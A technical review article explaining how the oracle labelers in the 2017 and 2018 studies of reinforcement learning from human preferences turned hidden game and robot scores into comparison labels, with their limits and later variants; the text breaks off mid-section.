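# The game score as a simulated labeler in early experiments on learning from preferences

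## Learning a reward from comparisons, and why the experimenters hid the score

Learning from preferences trains a machine-learning system toward a goal that nobody has written down as a formula. A person repeatedly compares two examples of the system's behavior and picks the better one, and these choices are used in place of the formula. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to deep neural networks in two studies. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and systems that played Atari video games. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used Atari games again and added recordings of human play. In both studies, a program made many of the choices instead of a person. It read the true score, which the learning system could not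 see, and picked the example that had earned more. Such a program is called an oracle labeler (the two papers write "synthetic oracle"), and it stood in for a person who judges perfectly by the score.

### Tasks without a written reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting. At each step the agent receives an observation (in an Atari game, the picture on the screen), chooses an action and gets back a number called the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the total reward collected over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. Christiano and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99 for Atari, so a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 of a point scored immediately.

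All of this requires a reward. In Atari games the reward is the score, and in the standard simulated robot tasks it is a formula built from distances, positions and velocities. Many other tasks have no ready-made reward. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. For these, the designer would have to express success as a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximation often produces behavior that earns a high reward but isn't what the designer wanted.

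A person can get around the problem by demonstrating the task, so that the agent can copy the behavior or infer a reward from it. This fails when people cannot perform the task, as with a robot that has many joints and an inhuman shape. Ibarz and colleagues add that an agent that only imitates a person cannot do much better than that person. Judging behavior is easier for people than producing it, but a person cannot provide every reward, because deep reinforcement learning needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The two studies therefore trained a second neural network, the reward model, on a small number of human judgments and used its output, the learned reward, to supply the rest of the feedback.

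### The training loop

In the 2017 version, three processes run asynchronously. In the first, the agent acts in the environment, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to maximize the learned reward. The second cuts the agent's recent behavior into clips of one to two seconds and sends pairs of them to a labeler, who prefers one clip, declares a tie, or answers that the two cannot be compared. The system discards the pairs that cannot be compared and stores the other answers in a database as comparison labels. The third process fits the reward model to the database and passes the updated model back to the agent.

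Labeling continues throughout training because the agent keeps reaching situations that the early clips didn't show and that the reward model has no training data for. This happens as the agent improves or discovers odd ways of earning learned reward. Christiano and colleagues collected a batch of labels before training began, using clips of an agent acting at random (a quarter of all labels in the robot tasks, 500 labels in Atari), and then reduced the rate of labeling as training went on. In Atari they also fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old clips would not outweigh new ones.

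To choose which pairs the labeler would see, the 2017 study trained three reward models on different random samples of the database, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed, and kept those on which the models disagreed most. The researchers called this a crude measure of uncertainty and found that it worsened results on some tasks. Ibarz and colleagues instead used a single reward model and picked clips at random.

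### From choices to a reward function

A comparison label contains no reward, only the fact that one clip beat another. To get from one to the other, both studies treat the reward model as a predictor of the labeler's choices. Write $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ for the two clips, each a sequence of observations $o_t$ and actions $a_t$, and $\hat r(o_t, a_t)$ for the learned reward at step $t$. The predicted probability that the labeler prefers the first clip is

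$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

where the sign $\succ$ means "is preferred to", the superscripts say which clip a step belongs to, and each sum runs over the steps of one clip. (The Atari reward models look only at the screen and ignore the action.) This is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons, and chess players know a close relative of it as the Elo rating. Only the difference between the two sums matters. If the learned rewards add up to the same total, the prediction is 50 percent; a lead of one unit makes it 73 percent, and a lead of two units 88 percent.

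Fitting means choosing $\hat r$ so that these predictions agree with the labels, as measured by the cross-entropy loss:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \Big( \mu_1 \log p + \mu_2 \log (1 - p) \Big)$$

The sum runs over all labeled pairs in the database. For each pair, $p$ is the probability that the formula above gives to the first clip, which leaves $1 - p$ for the second. The label $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ has three possible values: $(1, 0)$ if the first clip won, $(0, 1)$ if the second did, and $(0.5, 0.5)$ for a tie. If the model gives the first clip an 88 percent chance, the pair adds about 0.13 to the loss when the first clip won and about 2.1 when the second did. A tie pulls the two totals toward each other, since its contribution is smallest when the prediction is 50 percent. The labels compare whole clips rather than single steps, but the model can learn which moments in a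 clip earned the preference because the same kinds of moment recur across thousands of pairs.

Both teams also allowed for careless labelers by assuming that one answer in ten is a coin flip, which Ibarz and colleagues write as replacing $\hat P$ with $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. This keeps the predicted probability between 5 and 95 percent, so a single wrong label can add at most about 3 to the loss. Without that limit, one wrong label on an obvious pair could distort the fit badly.

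Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the learned reward. If two clips are the same length, adding a constant to the reward at every step raises both clips' totals equally, so the predicted preference doesn't change. The experimenters therefore rescaled the reward model's output to a fixed mean and spread before training the agent on it.

### The set-up of the two studies

Christiano and colleagues used eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, in which a simulated body has to run, swim, reach for a point or balance a pole, and seven Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q\*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. On every task they compared three sources of guidance: human labels, oracle labels, and the true reward, which an ordinary reinforcement learning agent received at every step. In the robot tasks, people supplied 700 labels, and the oracle supplied 350, 700 or 1,400.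 In the Atari games, people supplied 5,500 labels, and the oracle supplied 3,300 or 5,500. Most of the people were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm, but one of the researchers labeled two robot tasks because time was short.

The 2018 study reused six of those games. It left out Space Invaders, for which no recordings of human play were available, and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent that explores at random rarely scores any points. An expert game tester had recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then produced some play of its own for labeling. The researchers trained the reward model on those first labels, then trained the agent on the recordings again with the learned rewards attached. Training continued for 500 rounds of 100,000 steps, with new labels and a refitted reward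 model after each round. A full run used 6,800 labels, and shorter schedules used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many. In some runs the researchers added labels automatically by pairing early clips of the agent with clips of the expert and marking the expert's as better. They ran most experiments with the oracle labeler and used human contractors for one configuration, at the full and half schedules.

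The recordings and the different learning algorithms are both reasons not to compare scores across the two papers directly. The 2017 agents improved their policy directly, while the 2018 agents used deep Q-learning, in which an agent learns to estimate the value of each action and chooses accordingly.

### Why test on tasks that already have a score

Christiano and colleagues built their method for tasks without a reward function, but they tested it on games that have one so that they could measure how well it worked. In their definition, a reward function *generates* a set of preferences if the preferred clip is always the one with the higher total reward. An agent that learns well from such preferences should earn a high total reward under that same function, so anyone who knows the function can score the agent. They had no such score for goals without a known reward. When they taught a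 one-legged robot to do backflips, for example, they could only film it and ask whether the result looked right.

A known reward also lets researchers replace human labelers with an oracle that answers from that reward. The contractors took three to five seconds for an average comparison, or between half an hour and five hours for each run. The researchers put the cost of 5,000 labels at about 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, somewhat more than the 25 dollars of computing for an Atari run. Paying for labels would therefore become expensive over hundreds of experiments. An oracle answers immediately and for free, and Ibarz and colleagues give this faster experimentation, together with objective scoring, as their reasons for working with Atari. The 2017 curves reflect the difference, since each human curve comes from one run, while the oracle curves average five runs in the robot tasks and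 three in Atari. The team also used only oracle labels when it removed parts of the method one at a time to see which mattered.

The experiments count as learning from preferences only if the agent and its reward model have no access to the score except through the comparisons. Withholding the reward signal was not enough, because Atari games print the score on the screen, and a reward model that takes screen images as input could have learned to read the digits. Both teams therefore painted the score area black. In BeamRider the 2017 team also covered the count of remaining enemy ships, and in Enduro, a racing game, the speedometer. They found a less obvious source of information in the way episodes end. If an episode stops whenever the robot falls over or the player dies, the agent can learn from this what to avoid, so they removed those signals as well.

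The agent still gets a little information about the score, because the oracle labeler uses it to compare clips. A full run in the 2018 study compares 6,800 pairs of 25-step clips, which total 340,000 steps out of the 50 million that the agent takes. An ordinary agent receives the reward at every step.

### Simulated labelers before 2017

Both learning from comparisons and simulating the person who makes them had been done before. In 2011 Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, described a loop in which a robot demonstrates a policy and an expert ranks it against earlier ones. The system uses the rankings to estimate how good a policy is, and the robot uses that estimate to find its next candidate. They had swarms of small robots in mind, where a designer knows what the swarm should achieve but not what each robot should be rewarded for.

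Their next version needed fewer rankings because it chose more carefully what to show. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) tested it with a rule in place of the expert, "for the sake of reproducibility". In a simulated cancer treatment, the rule favored the course with the smallest sum of tumor size and drug toxicity after twelve months. In the mountain car problem, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, it favored the run that reached the top soonest or came closest. The researchers also measured success in the cancer task by the sum that decided the rankings, which makes this rule a close precursor of the 2017 oracle labeler. It ranked whole runs, though, and the policies were tiny by later standards, with only 37 parameters in the car's network. After about fifteen rankings, the method matched a rival that started from an expert demonstration.

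Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also published in 2012, asked their expert to compare two short clips that start from the same state. They too automated the expert, but their program measured how far each clip strayed from what a hand-designed target policy would have done. If $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two distances, it chose the first clip with probability $\Phi((d_2 - d_1)/\sigma_r)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_r$ sets the amount of noise. Clips equally far from the target had an equal chance of being chosen. The experimenters never gave the learner the environment's reward. They used it only to evaluate the final policy on four small control problems, such as balancing a pole or a bicycle.

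The 2012 paper already used a hidden reward to evaluate results, but its labels came from the same statistical model that the learner used to interpret them, not from that reward. This was a favorable test, since it shows that the inference works when its assumptions about the expert are true. Christiano and colleagues, who took their way of asking for comparisons largely from this paper, remark that it is unclear whether the method would work with real human feedback.

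Real people took part in some of the early work. In *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, a human expert stated preferences among the behaviors of a small wheeled robot. *Programming by Feedback*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), extended the approach to the humanoid robot Nao and included an explicit model of human error. In that model, the user never errs when one behavior is better by more than some threshold. Below the threshold, the chance of a correct answer falls steadily toward one half as the difference shrinks. The 2017 study instead used a constant error rate, on the assumption that people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious.

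Christiano and colleagues present the move to deep networks and much harder tasks as their main contribution, and say earlier methods relied on hand-coded features. That is a little unfair to *APRIL*, which built its features automatically by clustering the agent's sensor and motor readings. But *APRIL* still estimated a run's quality with a simple weighted sum, and nobody had tried it on anything like raw Atari images. The more important novelty for testing whether a program can stand in for a person was that human and oracle labels were used to train the same learning method on the same deep-learning tasks, with the results scored by the same hidden reward. The comparison was not exact, because the contractors worked at uneven rates while the program answered immediately, but it was close enough to measure the difference between a person's judgment and the score.

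## How the score is turned into comparison labels

### The labeling rule

For each pair of clips, the oracle labeler adds up the true reward earned in each clip and prefers the clip with the larger total. Equal totals give a tie. If $r_t$ is the true reward at step $t$ and $R(\sigma) = \sum_t r_t$ is the total for a clip $\sigma$, the label is

$$(\mu_1, \mu_2) = \begin{cases} (1, 0) & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) > R(\sigma^2) \\ (0, 1) & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) < R(\sigma^2) \\ (0.5, 0.5) & \text{if } R(\sigma^1) = R(\sigma^2) \end{cases}$$

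In Atari, both studies used clips of 25 agent steps. Each step covers four frames, so a clip runs for 100 frames, or about 1.7 seconds. In the robot tasks, a clip lasted 1.5 seconds, or 15 to 60 steps depending on the task. The rule always produces one of the three labels, so the oracle never labels two clips as incomparable.

Only the steps within a clip count, and they count equally. If a player's torpedo hits its target just after the clip ends, the shot earns no credit. Christiano and colleagues gave their human labelers written instructions to judge the same way, by considering only events they witnessed in the clip and ignoring how many lives the player had left or which level it had reached. The labels therefore carry no direct information about plans that take longer than a clip to produce results. The agent has to find those plans itself by maximizing learned reward over long stretches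 of play.

In some of the 2018 runs, Ibarz and colleagues added automatic labels that always favored the expert's clip, regardless of the score. A clip of the expert crossing an empty room could therefore be preferred to one in which the agent scored. The full schedule had 1,000 of these labels, twice as many as the first batch of ordinary labels.

### Ties

Many games award points only occasionally, so the player often scores nothing in either clip of a pair. The oracle then records a tie, even if the player is heading for a key in one clip and standing still in the other.

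Longer clips make it less likely that both sides of a comparison contain no points. Suppose that one step in fifty earns a point and that these steps are scattered at random. If the labeler compared single steps, about 96 percent of pairs would contain no points. With 25-step clips, about 60 percent of clips are empty, so both clips are empty in about 36 percent of pairs. But if one step in five hundred earns a point, both 25-step clips are empty in about 90 percent of pairs.

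Christiano and colleagues report that pairs in which neither clip earned points were fairly common in games with sparse rewards, but that ties never made up a large majority of their data because they compared clips rather than single moments. They add that ties are still quite informative for training the reward model as long as they are not too common. Ties help the model learn that most of what happens on the screen is worth nothing, but not which events are worth something.

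The 2018 study added two games in which this matters more. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, a high proportion of the pairs were ties, and Ibarz and colleagues say that sparse rewards made learning harder because fewer labels were informative. (Ties also put a floor under the reward model's loss, which makes the loss hard to compare between games.)

In Enduro, the player earns points continuously at a rate that depends on the car's speed, so two clips that look the same can differ by a single point, and the oracle prefers the one with the extra point. The 2017 instructions asked people to mark a tie whenever two clips looked about the same, so a person following them would have done that here. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model learned the events that change the score a lot, such as crashes, but not these tiny differences, and the agent still played well.

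Exact ties must have been very rare in the robot tasks, because the reward is calculated from positions and velocities, and two sums of such rewards are almost never equal.

### What a label leaves out

A single pair shows what passes from the score to the reward model. Suppose that the first clip earned 3 points and the second earned 1. The oracle gives the label $(1, 0)$. Suppose also that the reward model, partway through its training, assigns the clips totals of 0.8 and 0.3. Its predicted probability that the first clip wins is

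$$\hat P = \frac{e^{0.8}}{e^{0.8} + e^{0.3}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5}} \approx 0.622$$

and the pair adds $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.47$ to the loss. With the allowance for random answers that both studies used, the probability becomes $0.9 \times 0.622 + 0.05 \approx 0.610$ and the loss becomes about 0.49. Either way, the next round of fitting will push the first clip's total up relative to the second's.

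If the first clip had earned 100 points instead of 3, the label would still be $(1, 0)$, the loss would be the same, and fitting would move the two totals by the same amount. Ibarz and colleagues illustrate this with a reward of 10, which gets the same label whether it is compared with 11 or 100.

The reward model can recover some of the missing information by combining pairs. If its training data also includes a comparison in which the 100-point clip beats the 11-point clip, it can put the three clips in order. This requires the linking pair to be sampled, and the order still doesn't show how far apart the clips are. Clips that contain several events help more. If a clip with one large prize beats a clip with four small ones, the large prize must be worth more than four small ones. But a clip lasts only 1.7 seconds, so the comparisons can show at most that the large prize is worth more than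 the greatest number of small prizes that fit in that time. Beyond that limit, a prize worth ten times as much as a small one wins the same comparisons as a prize worth a hundred times as much.

Discarding magnitudes can also be useful. Christiano and colleagues tried an oracle that gave each clip's total reward as a number, and they trained the reward model to predict that number. In the robot tasks, this worked much worse than comparisons. The researchers think this was because the scale of the rewards varies a great deal, which makes the numbers hard to predict. In Atari, the two methods performed clearly differently on individual games, but neither was consistently better.

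In the Atari version of that test, the researchers limited each reward to the range from −1 to 1, as is common in Atari research, so the model effectively had to predict only whether a reward was positive or negative. They used the same limit for their Atari agents in general, so the agents that learned directly from the score could not tell a 10-point event from a 100-point event either. The 2017 paper does not say whether the oracle added up the points before or after this step. If it added them up afterwards, it would have preferred a clip with two small prizes to a clip with a single large one.

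### How much of the reward reaches the agent

The labeled clips of a full 2018 run contain 340,000 steps, or 0.68 percent of the agent's experience, and slightly less if some of the randomly chosen clips overlap. The 5,500 labels of a 2017 Atari run cover at most 275,000 of 50 million steps, or 0.55 percent.

Even these percentages overstate how much information the reward model gets, because it receives only one of three possible answers for each pair of clips, not the reward for any of those steps. A choice among three answers carries at most $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits, so 6,800 labels give the system at most about 10,800 bits, or 1.3 kilobytes, of information about the score.

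Ibarz and colleagues compare their agents with agents that learned from the true reward at every step. They acknowledge that the oracle makes the true reward indirectly available to their own agents, but say that a fair comparison would let the other agents see the reward on only 1 percent of their steps. They expected agents limited in this way to do very badly, but did not report a result. The labels are more useful because they train a reward model. Once the model has learned from the labeled clips that shooting an enemy is good, it can supply a reward for every enemy shot in the other 99 percent of play.

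### The 10 percent error rate

The oracle in the 2017 experiments is sometimes described as deliberately programmed to give some wrong answers. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) write that Christiano and colleagues assumed a mislabeling rate of 10 percent, "implemented via preference label switching". On this reading, the program would have found the correct label for each pair and then reversed one label in ten.

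In the 2017 paper, the 10 percent is the reward model's allowance for random answers. It changes the formula that predicts the labels but not the labels themselves. The paper introduces the oracle separately, as a labeler whose preferences "exactly reflect reward in the underlying task", and mentions no added errors. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, likewise describes the simulated labeler in both early studies as an ideal teacher with perfect preferences.

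The assumed error rate also differs. A labeler who answers at random 10% of the time is wrong about 5% of the time, since half of the random answers are correct by chance, so the formula is $0.9\hat P + 0.05$. A labeler who reverses 10% of the labels is wrong 10% of the time, and the matching formula would be $0.8\hat P + 0.1$.

The reward model in the oracle runs therefore allowed for labeling errors even though the labeler made none. Neither paper mentions removing this allowance for these runs. The allowance probably did little harm, since it matters most when a label contradicts a confident prediction, and it raises the loss in the example above only from 0.47 to 0.49. Ibarz and colleagues tested labels with deliberate errors in a separate experiment on how much mistakes matter.

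In imitation, an open-source Python library for learning from demonstrations and preferences, the *preference comparisons* module has a setting for the share of random answers that the reward model assumes. It defaults to zero. A separate setting, in a different part of the program, controls how noisy the simulated labeler actually is.

### Changing the tasks to suit the labels

The oracle can only be as good as the reward it uses. The published versions of the tasks did not quite suit this purpose, so both teams altered them before running the experiments.

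The standard robot tasks subtract a penalty for large torques, the turning forces that the motors apply at the joints. A person watching a video of the robot cannot see torque, so two clips can look identical and still earn different rewards. Christiano and colleagues concluded that a reward with this penalty was a poor representation of what people would prefer, and they removed the penalty. The true reward in their robot experiments therefore differs from the published benchmark's. It depends on things a human labeler could judge, which also made the comparison between human and oracle labels fairer.

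Both teams hid the ends of episodes from the agent. Falling over or losing a game would then not have reduced the true reward, so they added a penalty in place of the ending. In the robot tasks, the penalty applies when the robot leaves the permitted range of positions. In Atari, the oracle subtracts it when an episode ends. The agent never receives the penalty directly and has to learn about it from the labels.

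Pong was the only Atari game without this penalty. Neither paper explains the exception, but a game of Pong ends when either side reaches 21 points, so a player who wins would have received the penalty too.

In the 2018 study, the oracle labeled clips by points minus the penalty, while the researchers graded the finished agents by the game score. The two measures probably differ little in most games, because an agent that avoids losing usually has more time to score.

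In one 2018 experiment, researchers painted over the score on the screen, but the painted area was in a slightly different place in the expert's recordings than in the agent's screens. This mismatch reduced the agent's score to zero in the games where training depended most on the recordings.

The practice of hiding episode endings has continued. By default, the imitation library stops with an error if episodes differ in length. According to its documentation, episodes of varying length leak information about the reward and can seriously distort an evaluation.

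### The submarine that never comes up for air

One of these changes had a clear side effect in Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, shoots fish and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. The submarine must surface before its air runs out, and surfacing with a full load of divers also earns points. Ibarz and colleagues found that their agent never learned to resurface in any version of the experiment, and that this limited its score.

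They blame the missing episode endings. In the normal game, running out of air too many times ends the episode, and the player loses the chance to earn more points. In the altered game, the agent receives only a small penalty when a game ends, and the submarine starts again with a full supply of air, so the agent experiences one continuous game. Staying down gave the agent more time to shoot enemies, and the extra points made up for the penalty.

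A larger penalty might have helped, but its effect on the labels is limited. The penalty affects a label only if a game ends during one of the two clips, and most clips do not include the end of a game. Once the penalty is large enough that a clip with a game ending loses to any clip without one, increasing it further changes no labels. The labels can therefore show that losing the game is worse than missing every point that could be earned in 1.7 seconds, but not that it is as bad as missing several minutes of play.

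The same limit affects the reward for the divers. Ibarz and colleagues say the preferences failed to capture how much more collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface is worth than shooting enemies. An agent that undervalues bringing the divers up has even less reason to surface.

The 2018 agent scored about 500 points in Seaquest when it learned from the labels and the recordings. An agent that used the same learning algorithm and recordings but received the true reward at every step scored 12,400. The expert's recorded games averaged about 74,000. The penalty can't explain all of the difference between the two agents, because the second agent also had far more information about the reward. The problem came from the reward that the rule used, and from how little of that reward a comparison of short clips can express. A more accurate oracle would not have fixed it, because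 the labels already followed the rule correctly.

### In what sense the reward is true

Ibarz and colleagues put the word "true" in quotation marks when they first write about Atari's reward functions. The reward is true only because the experimenters decided to treat it as the goal. They used it both to label clips and to grade the agents (apart from the penalty). Within the experiment the oracle cannot be wrong, because a better clip is defined as one with a higher total.

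The game score can be a poor description of what a player wants. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, the score does not go down when the player dies, though most people would consider dying bad play. The torque penalty is an even clearer case, because it was part of the true reward only until the researchers removed it.

The oracle has an advantage over people in any comparison because its labels come from the same score that decides the result. A person who cares about something other than points will look worse by this measure, even if they label carefully and consistently. When the studies report that human labels did worse than oracle labels on a game, this means that the human labels led to lower scores.

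### Later versions of the oracle labeler

Many later researchers have kept the hidden reward and changed the rule that turns it into labels. The most common change is to let the labeler choose at random, with better odds for the better clip. *B-Pref* uses the formula

$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(-\beta\,(R(\sigma^1) - R(\sigma^2))\big)}$$

where $R$ is again the true reward earned in a clip and $\beta$ sets how reliable the labeler is. At $\beta = 0$ every answer is a coin flip. As $\beta$ grows, the labeler approaches the 2017 oracle. This is the same Bradley–Terry model that the reward model uses to predict labels, but with the true reward in place of the learned one.

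A labeler of this kind makes mistakes, most often when the two scores are close. With $\beta = 1$, a clip that earned 3 points beats one that earned 1 point about 88 percent of the time. A clip that earned 11 points beats one that earned 10 only 73 percent of the time, and a clip that earned 100 points almost always beats one that earned 1. Over many pairs, the reward model can learn from these frequencies how large the differences are, as long as the labeler still makes some errors. The perfect oracle's labels leave this information out. The test is also easier in one respect, because the labels follow the statistical model that the learner assumes, as they did in the 2012 experiments of Wilson and colleagues.

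In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, Dong, He and colleagues (2026) use this probabilistic rule and call it common practice. They train a network on comparisons from many tasks so that it can adapt to a new task using a few more comparisons. The learner has no access to the reward, as in the 2017 work.

*B-Pref* also includes labelers with other human weaknesses, and its experiments add one weakness at a time:

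- a short-sighted labeler, which gives more weight to the end of a clip;
- a labeler that skips a pair when the clips earn too little to show any of the desired behavior;
- a labeler that declares a tie when the totals are close, even if they are not equal;
- a labeler that sometimes gives the wrong answer.

The wider definition of a tie would have changed many of the Enduro labels, because a single point decided between near-identical clips. It can also improve learning. On a hard task in which a four-legged robot has to walk, agents learned less well from the perfect oracle than from the labelers that skipped pairs or declared more ties. Metz and colleagues left out every pair whose rewards differed by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. To simulate errors, they added noise to the underlying reward before computing the labels, so that mistakes fell mostly on pairs with similar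 rewards.

Other researchers have tried to put the missing magnitude back into the label itself. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the label take any value between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for a tie, so that it could express how much better one clip is. Their oracle first finds the 10th and 90th percentiles of the rewards earned in all clips, $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$. If the first clip wins, its label is

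$$\hat z = 0.5 + 0.5 \times \frac{R(\sigma^1) - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}$$

with the fraction kept between 0 and 1. If the second clip wins, the label falls below 0.5 by the corresponding amount. Suppose that $R_{\min}$ is 0 and $R_{\max}$ is 100. A clip that earned 3 points then gets a label of 0.515 against a clip that earned 1, which is almost a tie, and a clip that earned 100 points gets a label of 1. Cao and colleagues report that agents trained on these labels earned more reward in simulated robot tasks than agents trained on the usual three.

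The formula uses only the winner's reward, so it does not quite measure what the researchers wanted. A clip that earned 100 points gets a label of 1 whether the other clip earned 1 point or 99. The label therefore reflects how good the winning clip is compared with clips in general, rather than its margin over the other clip.

The imitation library implements several of these rules. Its simulated labeler has a temperature setting, equivalent to $1/\beta$ in the formula above. At temperature 0, it follows the 2017 rule and labels ties 0.5. The default temperature is 1, so by default the labeler makes random errors. Another setting returns the probability itself as a graded label, which depends on how much the two clips' scores differ.

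Temperature has to suit the scale of the reward. At the default temperature of 1, a simulated labeler hardly ever makes an error in a game that awards points in hundreds, but it answers almost at random in a task with rewards of a few hundredths.

When the library measures how often the reward model predicts the right winner, it counts a tie as a win for the second clip, and a comment in the code warns that this makes the figure misleading. As of June 2026, the library's documentation lists labels computed from the true reward as the only kind available and mentions human labels as a possible future addition.

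## How well agents learned from oracle labels alone

### The robot tasks

A few hundred oracle labels were enough to teach the simulated robots their tasks. Christiano and colleagues trained agents on 350, 700 and 1,400 labels and averaged five runs for each number. On all eight tasks, agents with 700 labels nearly matched the average performance of agents that received the true reward at every step, though their learning was less stable and varied more between runs. At the contractors' speed, a person would need between 35 minutes and an hour to give 700 labels.

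These rewards were fairly easy to learn. The researchers note that every true reward in the set was a second-degree polynomial of the reward model's inputs, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs, their squares and their products. They say a simpler way of learning the reward was possible for these tasks alone, but they used a small neural network, with two layers of 64 units, because they wanted a method that would also work for more complicated goals.

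### Better than the true reward

With 1,400 labels, the agents did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward. This surprised the researchers, since the oracle's labels are based entirely on the true reward and contain only a little of its information.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* suggests that the learned reward was perhaps better shaped than the true reward. Reward shaping means rewarding intermediate steps toward a goal, and the paper's explanation is that the reward model gave positive rewards to any behavior that is usually followed by high reward. This is plausible because the model's loss depends only on the total reward it predicts for each clip. Suppose a robot pushes off with one leg and picks up speed half a second later. If a clip contains both moments, the model can credit the push, the speed or some of each, and fit the label equally well.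 An agent rewarded for the push learns sooner which movement to repeat.

The researchers conjectured this but did not test it. In the conference version of the paper, Christiano and colleagues add two other possible causes. One is small changes in the relative scale of the rewards. The other is entropy regularization, a bonus for keeping the choice of actions somewhat random, which makes the agent explore more. The team added this bonus when agents learned from the reward model, to help the agents cope with a reward that kept changing. Training an agent on the true reward with the same bonus and scaling would have helped separate the explanations, but the researchers report no such run.

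One of the three conference reviewers of the paper by Christiano and colleagues called the result "highly unexpected" and asked for a more rigorous analysis. The reviewer thought training on oracle labels should work strictly worse than training on the reward they came from, and found the proposed explanation unsatisfying. Another reviewer suspected that people judge a clip partly by how promising the situation looks, which would shape the reward. That could help explain good results from human labels, but not the oracle result, because the oracle only adds up the reward inside the clip.

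Agents trained on labels can do better than agents trained on the true reward. No agent can beat one that maximizes the true reward perfectly, but none of these agents did that. They all trained for a limited time, in which an agent can earn more true reward by learning from a substitute that is easier to learn from. The cause of the result is still unclear.

### The Atari games in 2017

Among the Atari games, agents with only 3,300 oracle labels matched or came close to agents trained on the true reward in BeamRider and Pong. In Seaquest and Q\*bert, they eventually came near that level but learned more slowly. In Breakout and Space Invaders, they never reached it but still improved substantially, often passing the first level of Space Invaders and scoring 20 points in Breakout, or 50 "with enough labels". Enduro was hard to learn from either oracle labels or the true reward.

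The paper is inconsistent about how many labels these agents had. Its Atari section first gives the label counts as 350, 700 or 1,400, which are the numbers from the robot tasks. This looks like a copying error, and it remains in the conference version. The same section later describes results with 3,300 oracle labels, and the tests that removed parts of the method used 5,500. When Ibarz and colleagues later compared their scores with the 2017 ones, they also listed 3,300 and 5,500 labels. They gave a Breakout score of 20 for both, so the 50 points may have come from runs with more than 5,500 labels.

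An open-source reproduction of the 2017 method, *learning from human preferences*, also trained an agent to play Pong from synthetic preferences.

An agent trained on oracle labels can score close to one trained on the true reward without playing well. In Seaquest, the 2017 agent scored about 1,200 points with 5,500 labels, which was near the score of the agent trained on the true reward. A year later, an agent that had both the true reward and recordings of an expert scored ten times as much.

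### The same kind of labels with a different learner

The score also depends on the algorithm that maximizes the learned reward. Ibarz and colleagues ran the preference method without any recordings, as in 2017, but with deep Q-learning as the learning algorithm. Their comparison gives these approximate scores:

| Game | 2017 agent, 3,300 labels | 2017 agent, 5,500 labels | 2018 agent, 3,400 labels | 2018 agent, 6,800 labels |
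|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 10,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 |
| Breakout | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Enduro | 0 | 0 | 1,400 | 1,600 |
| Pong | 20 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Q\*bert | 5,000 | 13,000 | 7,800 | 5,800 |
| Seaquest | 800 | 1,200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The 2018 agent did much better than the earlier one in Breakout and much worse in BeamRider, although an oracle following the same rule labeled the clips for both agents. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the differences to the learning algorithm. But they had also changed how they chose clips and used one reward model instead of three, so the algorithm may not explain all of the differences. Either way, a low score in one of these experiments is weak evidence of a problem with the labels.

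The experiments in *B-Pref* point the same way for simulated robots. They express each result as a normalized return:

$$\text{normalized return} = \frac{\text{average true return after training on comparison labels}}{\text{average true return after training on the true reward}}$$

A value of 1 means that agents trained on the labels did as well as agents trained on the reward itself. For two tasks with a robot arm, the researchers used the success rate instead. They rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer algorithm of the same type and compared it with PEBBLE, a later method that stores all of the agent's past experience and recalculates its rewards whenever the reward model changes. Over ten runs per condition, PEBBLE did better in most environments, with large gains on the robot arm tasks.

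PEBBLE normally has another advantage. Its agent first explores without any reward, so the first clips show more varied behavior. The researchers gave both methods this head start, so it can't explain the difference. They also chose tasks in which the agent reads its joint positions and earns reward continuously, so the test didn't involve learning from images or from rare rewards, the two things that made Atari hard.

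By 2026, there was no longer any dispute that agents could learn well from oracle labels alone. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference-based methods as successful on complex control tasks, but criticizes their assumption that an oracle will provide the labels.

### More labels, and recordings of an expert

In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues varied the number of labels more systematically. They compared schedules of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels, with three runs of each experiment. The full schedule began with 500 labels, and the rate of labeling after $T$ agent steps was then roughly proportional to

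$$\frac{5{,}000{,}000}{T + 5{,}000{,}000}$$

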